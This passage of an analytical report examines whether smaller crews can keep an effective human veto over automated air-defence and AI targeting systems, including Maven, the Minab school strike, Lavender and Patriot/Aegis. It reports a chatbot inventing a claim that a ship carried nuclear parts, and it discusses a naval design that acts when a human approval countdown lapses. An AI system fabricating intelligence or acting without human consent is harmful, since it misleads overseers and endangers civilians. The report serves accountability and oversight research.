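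The crew had about four minutes between the aircraft's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire, much longer than the Patriot crew had before firing at the Tornado. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had received warnings of an attack. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. Official investigators blamed the mistake largely on stress and on the crew's expectation of an attack, which led them to read the evidence as confirming one.

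Ding argues that the display made the error more likely. It gave the aircraft's altitude but did not show whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. To find out, an operator had to remember one reading and compare it with a later one in the middle of a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had pressed for an indicator that would do this automatically. His managers had reasonable objections, including limited screen space and doubts about whether the radar could measure the change reliably.

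Another possible explanation is that Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number and gave the old one to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the wrong aircraft. This would explain why several people reported a descent. Their agreement would also have been little evidence that the airliner was descending, because they had all used the same outdated number.

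Adding people to the control room would not have corrected a mistake that everyone shared. One person assigned only to compare successive altitudes, or to check the airliner against flight schedules, might have helped. The disaster shows that a well-staffed control room does not guarantee a sound decision, though a single case cannot show whether large crews generally do better than small ones.

After the Vincennes shootdown, the Navy spent more than ten years studying how crews make decisions. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that the Navy concluded that good decisions depend mainly on situation awareness, which requires deep technical and tactical knowledge. The Navy also concluded that crews must train as teams and practise situations that their drills do not cover. Fifteen years after the shootdown, the Army's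 board found that Patriot crews lacked this kind of training.

### The same automation under two doctrines

Patriot and Aegis can do much the same things automatically, so they are a useful pair for studying the effect of doctrine. Kahn and colleagues compare how the Army used Patriot with how the Navy used Aegis.

| | Patriot, US Army | Aegis, US Navy |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand or automatically | By hand, or by automatic rules that the crew can switch on separately |
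| Firing | With approval, or automatically unless stopped | With approval, or automatically unless stopped |
| Usual approach | Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Several qualified sailors work on identification, even when the system could do it |
| Attitude in training | Trust the system and react quickly | Expect equipment to fail and rely on trained judgment |
| Best-known failure | Crews accepted wrong labels in 2003 | The crew misread correct data in 1988 |

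Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army relied more on the machine and the Navy more on people, and that neither choice removed the risk of disaster. The warning is persuasive, but two sets of accidents cannot show which approach is safer. Patriot crews in Iraq mainly faced ballistic missiles, while the Vincennes had to identify a single aircraft during a sea battle. Each approach also guards against a different error, since a sceptical crew is more likely than a trusting one to catch a false label, but also more likely to reject a correct one.

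Their practical difference may also be smaller than the comparison implies. A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might be faulty and told crews to get as many other units as possible to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short and no correct reply came, they had to assume the contact was an enemy. A ship's crew following that rule could also have shot down the Tornado, unless another unit had recognised it in time.

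### Larger teams and wider networks

Immediately after the F/A-18's loss, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. This protected aircraft but, in Hawley's view, effectively removed Patriot from combat, because ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request permission. There were no more missile attacks during the war, so the rule was not tested. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

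The Army later found a less drastic way to slow the system down. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes Weapon Safe, a feature that requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement. It serves the same purpose as putting launchers on standby, but avoids the problem the tactical director encountered. The Army also added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught operators how to query the system's labels.

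The Fire Coordination Center, a larger command team that the Army modelled on the control room of an Aegis cruiser, was a more ambitious change. It would have taken over the decision to fire from the two people in the van. The Army tested it with new software in 2006, but the trial showed little about the effect of the extra staff because the soldiers had not trained properly on the new system. Mistaken attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that cause them were still common in the test. Five years later, Hawley reported that rapid staff turnover and slow training reform still kept crews from becoming expert. The Pentagon's test director had also found that Patriot now demanded more skill than the Army's training standard provided.

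Networks can supply both time and independent evidence. Data from a radar 60 kilometres closer to the threat would give a battery about 40 seconds' more warning of a missile travelling at 1.5 kilometres a second, and four minutes' more warning of an aircraft travelling at 250 metres a second. A second radar may also see the aircraft from another angle, or may have followed it since take-off. In 2003 a Patriot battery could be "very much alone", but the Defense Science Board expected Patriot's planned successor to benefit from such links and from radars that could see in every direction.

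The same links also allow an army to use fewer operators. Suppose four batteries with two operators each join a network, and a single team of six replaces the eight operators. When only one battery faces a decision, six people can examine it instead of two, which is safer. But if all four come under attack at once, there are only 1.5 operators per battery, which may be more dangerous than before unless software removes enough of the work.

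Modern links do not always prevent friendly fire. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely. Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet* appeared before investigators had published a cause, so it cannot establish whether the crew, the software or the links between them were at fault. To compare this case fairly with the wars of 2025 and 2026, investigators would need to know not only how many aircraft were lost, but also how many people shared each decision, how many seconds they had, and how many false targets they refused to shoot at.

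## AI targeting with small staffs

Air-defence crews have little time because something may be flying towards them. Staff who plan air strikes can usually take longer, but software can now propose targets so fast that staff can give each one only a few minutes. In this least visible form of crew reduction, the work multiplies while the staff stays the same or shrinks. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran in 2026. American missiles also hit a primary school that day.

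### From sensor to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its combat forces. The project's main software platform is the Maven Smart System, built largely by the data company Palantir, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a Georgetown University study, describes how an Army corps helped develop the system. The table combines the two accounts.

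| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Gather | Puts data from drones, satellites, radar and other sources on one map | Direct sensors and choose what to look at |
| Detect | Labels objects it recognises and draws a yellow box around them | Analysts confirm or correct the labels |
| Select | Helps to identify and rank possible targets | Staff choose targets and remove unlawful ones |
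| Match a weapon | Ranks available aircraft and other units by time to strike, distance and fuel | A user picks one |
| Approve | Passes the request up the chain of command | A commander approves or refuses it |
| Assess | Displays and stores images of the result | Analysts judge the damage |

In 2024 the version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven also proposes the direction of attack and the munitions to use, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

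This is management by consent. People can catch an error when they confirm a label, select a target or approve a strike, but each later check relies on the earlier ones. A commander who receives a finished proposal may not see the video behind it, and so may approve a label that an analyst confirmed too quickly. People also have no obvious reason to check what the software did not flag. For example, a program may correctly recognise a missile launcher but not flag that the building next to it is a clinic.

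Maven has also used Anthropic's Claude, a language model. Such models can summarise documents and look for patterns among thousands of detections. An official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. An analyst saves time by reading a summary but has to open the original document to see what the summary left out.

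Fixed targets, such as military bases, go through a longer process. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Central Command keeps a list of targets built up over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. Reviewers recheck each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they normally request a software comparison of old and new satellite images. A quick approval on the day may therefore follow years of work, which helps only if it is still accurate.

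According to Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven recognised objects with about 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. CSIS says the system has improved dramatically since then. That should reduce the number of wrong labels, but the research on rare targets suggests that analysts may catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

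### Twenty people and two thousand

The best-known claim about Maven and small staffs comes from Probasco's study, which says that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps's targeting cell had roughly 20 people, while the earlier cell "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members". CSIS repeats the comparison and calls it the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

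The corps did this in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers practised finding possible targets, identifying and locating them, ruling out those they could not lawfully attack, and assigning the rest to units that could fire. They began with simple simulations and worked up to firing live rounds at practice targets. Developers revised the software in 90-day cycles timed to match the exercises. In one case, soldiers noticed that a change in the weather had made an algorithm less accurate, and the developers improved it.

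Probasco's team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. The interviewees knew the system well, but many had helped build it and had reason to think well of it. The team wanted to explain how the system was built, so the study gives no source for the comparison with the 2003 cell and does not define "performance". The corps may have matched that cell's number of targets, its speed or its accuracy. Only a match in accuracy would show that 20 people can reject wrong recommendations as well as the larger staff could.

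The two headcounts also appear to measure different things. Twenty is the number of people in the cell, while 2,000 seems to include the wider staff who supported one. A fair comparison would add the people who supported the 18th Airborne Corps, such as intelligence analysts elsewhere, staff who train the computer-vision models and engineers who maintain the software. At least 21 companies took part in the development. If 380 people outside the cell were doing work that the 2003 count included, the comparison would be 400 with 2,000, a reduction of 80 per cent rather than 99 per cent.

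Oversight is also easier in an exercise than in a war. A firing range has no school beside the target, and a soldier who accepts a wrong label there kills nobody. The 2003 cell worked during an invasion, among civilians and against an enemy trying to hide.

Even so, a large saving in labor is plausible. Stanley said that staff had previously used eight or nine separate systems and moved detections between them by hand. Software can do this faster and with fewer copying mistakes. The exercises are reasonable evidence that a small cell with Maven can process targets quickly, but they don't show how often the cell would notice a bad target.

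### How long each target gets

Probasco reports that Army leaders want firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as decisions to attack one. The Pentagon has not published how many people checked targets in the Iran campaign, so the following figures are illustrations that assume the 20-person cell works first at the pace of the war and then at the Army's goal.

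| Recommendations | Staff time available for checking | Review time per recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 a day | 20 people working around the clock | 29 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 10 people on shift, a quarter of their time | 3.6 minutes |
| 342 a day | 10 people on shift, a quarter of their time | 10.5 minutes |
| 1,000 an hour | All 20 people, all of their time | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 an hour | 10 people on shift, a quarter of their time | 9 seconds |

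The first row is impossible because people have to sleep. The second allows for sleep and for other work, such as matching weapons and briefing commanders. The third spreads 13,000 targets evenly over 38 days. The Army's goal refers to firing units in general, so it may assume many more than 20 people.

These figures are in staff-minutes, so each person has less time if more than one person checks each target. In the second row, two people checking separately would have 1.8 minutes each. If every check took the full 3.6 minutes, a burst of targets would leave the ten people with a backlog. The backlog would delay strikes, but the delay would protect civilians only as long as the staff resisted pressure to clear the backlog by checking less.

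Staff can also spend more time on some targets than on others. Ten people with a total of 3,600 minutes for checking could spend one minute on each of 900 routine targets and 27 minutes on each of the other 100. The Swedish breast-screening programme saved work similarly, by sending only the riskiest examinations to two radiologists. The method fails when a dangerous error looks routine. For example, a school could pass as a routine target if the database still listed it as part of a naval base.

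*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, as saying that the time operators have to review targets is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. The arithmetic supports their concern, since a commander could approve every strike and still have no time to examine most of them. It cannot show that this happened in Iran, where the military may have assigned hundreds of people to the work. CSIS estimates that Maven has about 80,000 users across the armed forces and intelligence agencies but does not say how many check targets.

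### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. By 11 March, US forces had hit 5,500 targets and Israel 3,400, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), whose sources said both militaries were using Maven. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the American total passed 13,000 within 38 days. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article, says Maven supported almost all of the US strikes.

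Accounts differ on how large a role AI played in choosing the targets. The Decoder says that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti's sources say that people assembled the target lists years in advance. Both could be right if the software drew its suggestions from those lists. In that case, the human work behind the lists mattered as much as the software.

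Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. The benefits went beyond attacking more targets. An Air Force general credited AI with getting intelligence about threats to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. A pilot who learns of a missile site that much sooner has more time to avoid it, so the same technology can give one person more time to decide while giving another less.

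### The school at Minab

On the first day, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, including 120 children. Other counts differ, and Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports at least 168 deaths. The school was less than 100 yards from a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces. It was inside the base's perimeter until a wall was built between them some time between 2013 and 2016.

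*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account of what went wrong, which comes from officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg. US databases still listed the compound as an IRGC facility, although commercial satellite images had shown a football pitch and playground markings by 2018. An analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, so the strike's planners never saw the information. Staff fed the site into Maven with other candidates, and Maven returned it as a recommended target for the first day.

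The officials said that some personnel relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence. It is unclear why the personnel expected this. If the officials are right, the personnel made an omission error, a type of error that training did not reduce among Skitka's students.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts said the government is mainly responsible for data quality. This defence is fair if Maven did what its designers had promised, but it does not address the officials' complaint, which concerns what users believed the software would do. A warning that the system had not checked the age of a record might have corrected that belief.

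Albergotti's sources go further and blame people, not AI. They say analysts overlooked changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add that information to the database. The school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Software that compared images or searched the internet might have prevented the strike. The sources' account appeared in March, months before officials described the Pentagon review, but the two are compatible, since people created the bad record and other people then trusted a machine to catch it.

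The benefit of more review time is hard to judge. A reviewer who suspected that the building was a school could have confirmed it online in a minute or two, but one who did not might have spent half an hour rereading the same database entry. According to Bloomberg's sources, the pace of the first day reduced the time for further confirmation. But the site was a fixed target that reviewers could have examined long before the war, so the number of strikes that day cannot be the whole explanation. The intelligence staff behind the target list was not small either, since Albergotti describes thousands of people gathering and analysing the information.

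If the reviewers all started from the same database, they were not independent checks. An independent check would have required another source, such as a recent photograph or the analyst's note from 2019.

After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence on a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. This suggests that more automation can solve part of the problem. But it may also give users better reason to hold the belief that misled them at Minab, and make them less likely to look for errors the new functions miss.

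The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. Associated Press (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the school site. Egypt Independent reports that, according to members of Congress, an investigating officer submitted a first version of the findings in April and Central Command has kept them since. A United Nations inquiry found reasonable grounds in September to believe the United States had committed a war crime, because it had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Pentagon declined to comment on that conclusion.

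O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by 26 November. The public therefore does not know how many people reviewed the site, how long they spent on it, what Maven showed them or whether anyone asked for a comparison of old and new images.

### Fewer people looking for civilians

The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the teams responsible for reducing harm to civilians. Torpey reports that these teams had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people across the department. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody on any of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the missiles were launched.

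Cutting civilian-harm specialists is crew reduction in its simplest form, and it removed a different kind of check. These specialists look for reasons not to attack, while most people in a targeting process look for things to attack. They may also consult different sources, such as maps of schools and hospitals. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, describes a Pentagon programme, launched in 2022 and ended in 2025, that called for planners to map the presence of civilians in real time and analyse the risks in depth before an attack. Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

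That is an informed judgment by people who may have worked on the programme, but it can't be tested. The loss of capacity is easier to estimate. On a day with 1,000 targets, one specialist on a 12-hour shift would have 43 seconds for each, while ten would have a little over seven minutes. A real team would concentrate on the riskiest cases. Ten people could have examined 120 sites in detail, spending an hour on each, though Minab might not have been among them.

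The Pentagon has tried to replace some of its civilian protection work with software. *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Pentagon scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining staff's work. An assistant could help one person search far more records. But if it draws on the same outdated intelligence as the targeting staff, it will not replace a colleague who knows where else to look. Scrapping a database also makes it harder to learn from earlier mistakes.

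### What happened in Somalia

Maven's early use in Somalia offers a longer record. Manson reports that it arrived at an air base there in December 2017. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the civilian casualty monitor Airwars, Shabibi (2026) compared the two years before that date with the two years after. The Intercept also published the study, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

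| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum count | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. On these counts, more frequent strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and deadlier strikes for about 19. Maven could have contributed to either, by helping forces find more targets or by leading them to choose worse ones.

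The data cannot show that Maven made strikes in Somalia more frequent or more dangerous to civilians. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had declared part of the country an "area of active hostilities", which relaxed the rules on strikes there and could have had the same effects. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare them with other strikes. The Intercept acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the role of AI is nearly impossible to establish. The 2017 version of Maven mainly recognised objects in video, so its record is a weak guide to the much broader system in use in 2026.

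The study is more useful as a challenge to claims that Maven made strikes safer, because Shabibi found no evidence of an improvement. If better detection had greatly reduced civilian harm, one might expect the rate of harm per strike to have fallen, though looser rules could have hidden the improvement.

An aid can detect something correctly and still contribute to a disputed attack. During the 2019 raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander still had to work out who was in it, and called in a strike. The strike killed two men, and a third, named Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his account and never released the results of a second review.

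### Lavender and the 20 seconds

The best-known figure for review time comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, which the officers said used AI to identify suspected militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians early in the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

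According to the officers, a check of a sample had found Lavender right about 90 per cent of the time. If that rate held for all 37,000 people, Lavender would have wrongly marked about 3,700 of them. Confirming that a target was male could catch cases where the system had marked a woman, but it could not distinguish a male civilian from a male militant. Spending longer on the same check would not have helped. The officers were therefore describing a problem with what they checked as well as how quickly they checked it.

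The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts had to check independently that each target was allowed under the military's rules and international law.

Later that month The Guardian reported on a video of a 2023 talk in which an officer in Israel's signals-intelligence unit described using machine learning to find new suspects who resembled known militants. The video is hard to reconcile with the military's denial that it used AI in this way. But the officer also said that people made the decisions, and the talk does not confirm the 20-second figure, which comes from unnamed officers and may describe only one team or one period of the war.

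The military's rules and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, since a unit under pressure may do less than its rules require. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, and what material they opened, would help settle the question. For now, the 20-second figure is a serious allegation about how some officers worked, and it should not be used as an average for Israeli targeting or an estimate for Maven.

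### What analysts did before

The case for automation starts with how much staff time the old system wasted. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff had once spent about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent gathering it. His estimate is rough and he has a stake in Maven's reputation, but it fits the other accounts of people moving information between eight or nine systems. If it is even approximately right, the larger staffs did much less checking than their size suggests.

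On Cukor's figures, an analyst on a ten-hour shift would spend 18 minutes analysing. If software cut the time spent collecting data to half the shift, the analyst would have five hours for analysis, about 17 times as much. With ten times as many targets and the same staff, each target would still get about 1.7 times as much analysis as before. The claimed gains from computer vision and language models, if they multiply, would allow 50 times as many targets, and each would then get about a third as much analysis as before. Halving the staff would halve the analysis per target in both cases.

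Automation can free time for judgment, but only if commanders do not use all the time it saves to strike more targets or employ fewer people. Feldstein thinks they have used it mainly to strike more targets and have mistaken the number of strikes for progress towards victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told the Pentagon that US forces had mostly exhausted their list of targets in Iran. That suggests they could have spent longer assessing some fixed sites and still had time to strike them, though delay might have lost them the advantage of surprise or let Iran move equipment.

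Automation also lets people see evidence that no staff could have examined by hand. The satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Before Maven, some drone footage went unwatched. Nobody saw any evidence of civilians in that footage, so a system that finds such evidence could make strikes safer even with a small staff. But the software has to be designed to detect civilians. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such functions, so they don't get them. In Lewis's experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies existing methods can make the same error faster.

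CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour or the quality of judgment. The system removes enough clerical work to justify the claim that this is possible, but the published evidence does not show how often it has happened. The figures measure targets and speed, and none counts the wrong recommendations that people rejected.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

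The most direct test would be to plant known errors in realistic target proposals, such as an outdated record or the wrong location for a clinic, and count how many each team caught. Researchers would need to test large and small teams, each with and without Maven, at several speeds. Comparing all four combinations would separate the effect of the software from that of the smaller staff, which the Navy's trial of new air-defence consoles could not do. If small teams with Maven caught as many errors as large teams without it, even at wartime speed, the case for small staffs would be strong. If they kept up the pace but caught fewer, the time Maven saved would not have gone into judgment.

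Records from real operations could show whether a laboratory result held in war. For each type of target, the Pentagon could publish how long people spent checking recommendations, how often they rejected them and how many people were on duty. A low rejection rate alone could mean either that the software was accurate or that people approved everything. Planted errors would help distinguish between these explanations. The Pentagon would also have to count rejections by analysts early in the process, since a commander may see few bad targets if analysts have already removed them.

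Investigators would also need to find out what each strike hit. Lewis argues that the biggest risk is failing to check the results afterwards, because an armed force that doesn't check cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse. If the Pentagon disclosed which strikes had used AI, researchers could compare the rate of civilian harm in similar strikes with and without it, under the same rules of engagement. With that information, the Somalia study could have come much closer to an answer.

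Near misses deserve the same attention. Torpey mentions a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran, and the US military nearly boarded the ship. A full account would record who noticed the error, what evidence they used, and how much time they had left.

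## What could keep the human veto effective

Most proposals for strengthening the human veto require staff time, and a smaller crew has less of it. A measure that works for a well-staffed crew may therefore fail for a small one. The main proposals are to train operators, redesign the software, test crew sizes before approving them and write firmer rules.

### Training

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers resist bad advice better than civilians do. In a May 2025 survey, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

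Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to judge each aircraft by its wings and tail. In most trials they then received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. In the easier trials, participants could see everything they needed to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
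| Aircraft identified correctly in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Changed their answer after advice (summary tables) | 23% | 14% |
| Changed their answer after advice (main text) | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all easy AI trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice when it was wrong (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected right AI advice, share of all easy AI trials | 45.1% | 44.4% |

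The cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than the public in both sets of switching rates the paper gives. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it less than half as often as the public did.

The nearly equal rates of rejecting right advice are harder to interpret because they appear to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice and who had no reason to switch. The number of trials is close to the total for all easy trials with AI advice, and the figures imply that participants "rejected" right advice more than 80 per cent of the time. Cadets, who identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly during practice, would often have agreed with right advice from the start. The same problem may make the cadets' advantage in resisting wrong advice look smaller than it was. Bad advice could not make people switch if they were already wrong, and the public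 did little better than guess during practice.

Cadets also switched more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent of trials) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). The public switched about equally often in both cases. Paying attention to testing is sensible in real work, although what participants were told about testing in this experiment did not indicate the adviser's accuracy.

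The experiment cannot show that military training made the difference, because the cadets also knew more about AI and were more often men, and public use of AI had grown in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap matters little because the task does not depend on technical knowledge. The cadets' advantage also remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and trust in AI. But the cadets worked alone, without combat pressure, for a median of 12 minutes, and the advice was wrong about half the time. The experiment did not test omission errors, long watches or crew size.

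Training can work for a small crew, and money saved by cutting posts could pay for more of it. But training cannot give the crew more time to check the aid's advice. In Skitka's experiment, teaching students about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. People also need retraining when the software changes. In their 2024 study of Patriot and Aegis, Kahn and colleagues describe how Boeing added flight-control software to the 737 MAX without explaining it well to pilots. Two crashes linked to the software killed 346 people.

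CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends examinations for people who use decision aids in lethal operations and regular certification of their units. If developers kept revising Maven every 90 days, as they did during the Army's exercises, an operator who qualified a year ago might be using a substantially different system. A small crew would have to release people for retraining several times a year, so its minimum size should allow for their absence.

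### Automation that helps at peaks

Adaptive automation takes over some tasks when an operator is overloaded and returns them when the load falls. It could help a crew that has enough people for most of a watch but too few for its busiest minutes. Operators do more of the work themselves in quiet periods, so they should also stay more alert and in better practice than if the software did everything.

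The software has to detect the overload. *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control* describes a Dutch design that keeps two records of each ship and aircraft, one with the software's conclusions and one with the operator's. If the records increasingly differ and the operator reacts slowly to new information, the software classifies the operator as falling behind. It also counts the contacts, because more contacts require more attention, and unknown or hostile ones require the most. A separate safeguard activates when a contact gets too close before anyone has identified it.

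Researchers tested adaptive automation with four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy. Each identified contacts and defended the ship from a simulated ship's console in demanding scenarios of about 20 minutes. *Adaptive Automation Based on an Object-Oriented Task Model*, apparently an account of the same experiment, reports an efficiency gain of 60 per cent overall and 65 per cent in the more complicated scenarios. The researchers found no harmful side effects, and the operators' ratings of workload and trust did not change.

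This is encouraging for small crews, and the researchers cited staffing cuts as a reason for the work. But they tested only eight people and did not compare crew sizes. Efficiency also doesn't measure how many wrong labels an operator catches.

The way the software detects overload could even weaken the veto, because the two records also differ when the operator has corrected a software error. Software that treats every disagreement as a sign of overload might take work away from the operator who is correcting it. Designers could reduce this risk by counting only disagreements over labels the operator has not reviewed.

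*Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026), a newer Dutch proposal for uncrewed naval boats, sets the degree of automation separately for each step. The software filters and interprets sensor data and carries out routine manoeuvres by itself. For actions that could escalate a conflict, it requests human approval and shows a countdown. This would let one person concentrate on the few decisions that matter most.

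However, in the detailed design the software also acts when the countdown runs out. This makes it management by exception, although the designers call it "human-approved". A small, busy crew would be the most likely to miss the deadline. Cancelling the action instead would still require consent, but could be fatal if the action was meant to stop an incoming missile. The proposal is still a concept, and only four naval experts assessed its interfaces. Van Tuijn and colleagues themselves warn of over-reliance and confusion about who is in control.

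### Asking for a human judgement first

An interface can also require people to commit to an answer before it shows them the machine's. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies with 19,774 participants. In one study, 199 people chose substitute ingredients with help from an AI. Interfaces that made them think harder reduced their reliance on wrong recommendations more than simple explanations did. Participants liked these interfaces less, and people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited most.

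Several of the studies suggest that people agree with an AI more often when they see its answer first. But if people answer first, they may cling to a mistaken answer, or stop checking when the AI's answer matches theirs, even if both relied on the same outdated record. The West Point experiment doesn't show which order is better, because everyone answered before seeing the advice.

A small staff may not have time to judge every case twice. An extra minute per case is feasible when each recommendation gets half an hour, but not when it gets nine seconds. The staff could instead judge only a random sample and the most dangerous cases before seeing the software's answer. The random sample would also show how often people and the software disagree when neither has influenced the other.

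Explanations of an AI's recommendation often make a wrong answer more convincing. Romeo and Conti found that complex explanations can overload people and that very simple ones can mislead them when the AI is wrong. In a study of 731 people solving mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI only under specific conditions. The researchers argued that people use an explanation when it saves effort on a hard task. For a targeting staff, a recent photograph beside the recommendation may therefore be more useful than a paragraph of reasons.

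Warnings can help too. In a study of 93 people choosing job candidates, those who knew the system could make errors checked its output more. Making people responsible for the result had no significant effect. In the chemical-plant experiments, by contrast, people monitored more when they expected individual feedback. Measuring whether people check may matter more than making them formally responsible.

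Displays of uncertainty could be especially useful to a small crew because they show which recommendations most need checking. Suppose software reports 99 per cent confidence in 80 recommendations and 80 per cent confidence in another 20. If those figures are accurate, about 0.8 of the first group and 4 of the second will be wrong, so a crew that checked only the 20 uncertain cases would see about five in six of the errors. But the software may report high confidence that a building matches its database entry when the entry is years out of date. Displays should therefore also show the age and source of the data, and the crew should still check some of the high-confidence recommendations.

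### Approving a crew size by test

The simplest protection against crew cuts is a legal minimum, such as the rule that airliners must have two pilots. Inspectors can easily enforce it, but the number may be out of date if the work or equipment has changed. An organisation can also meet the minimum with exhausted or inexperienced people.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission normally requires at least four licensed operators on shift for a single working reactor. A company that wants fewer can apply for an exemption, supported by an analysis of the operators' tasks and simulator tests with real crews. NuScale, which designs small reactors, first proposed six licensed operators for a control room that could run up to 12 reactors. The Commission later accepted a plan for three. The reactors can cool themselves in an emergency, which removes some of the operators' most urgent work.

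This process puts the burden of proof on the organisation that wants the smaller crew, without assuming that more people are always safer. A military version would need a major additional test of whether targeting staff reject wrong advice from their own software, since nuclear tests mainly examine whether the crew can run the plant and deal with its failures.

Testing how people respond is more reliable than assuming how they will. According to Kahn and colleagues, US investigators examined the two fatal 737 MAX flights and a third that narrowly avoided a crash. On all three, the pilots' responses did not match the assumptions Boeing had used to classify the danger.

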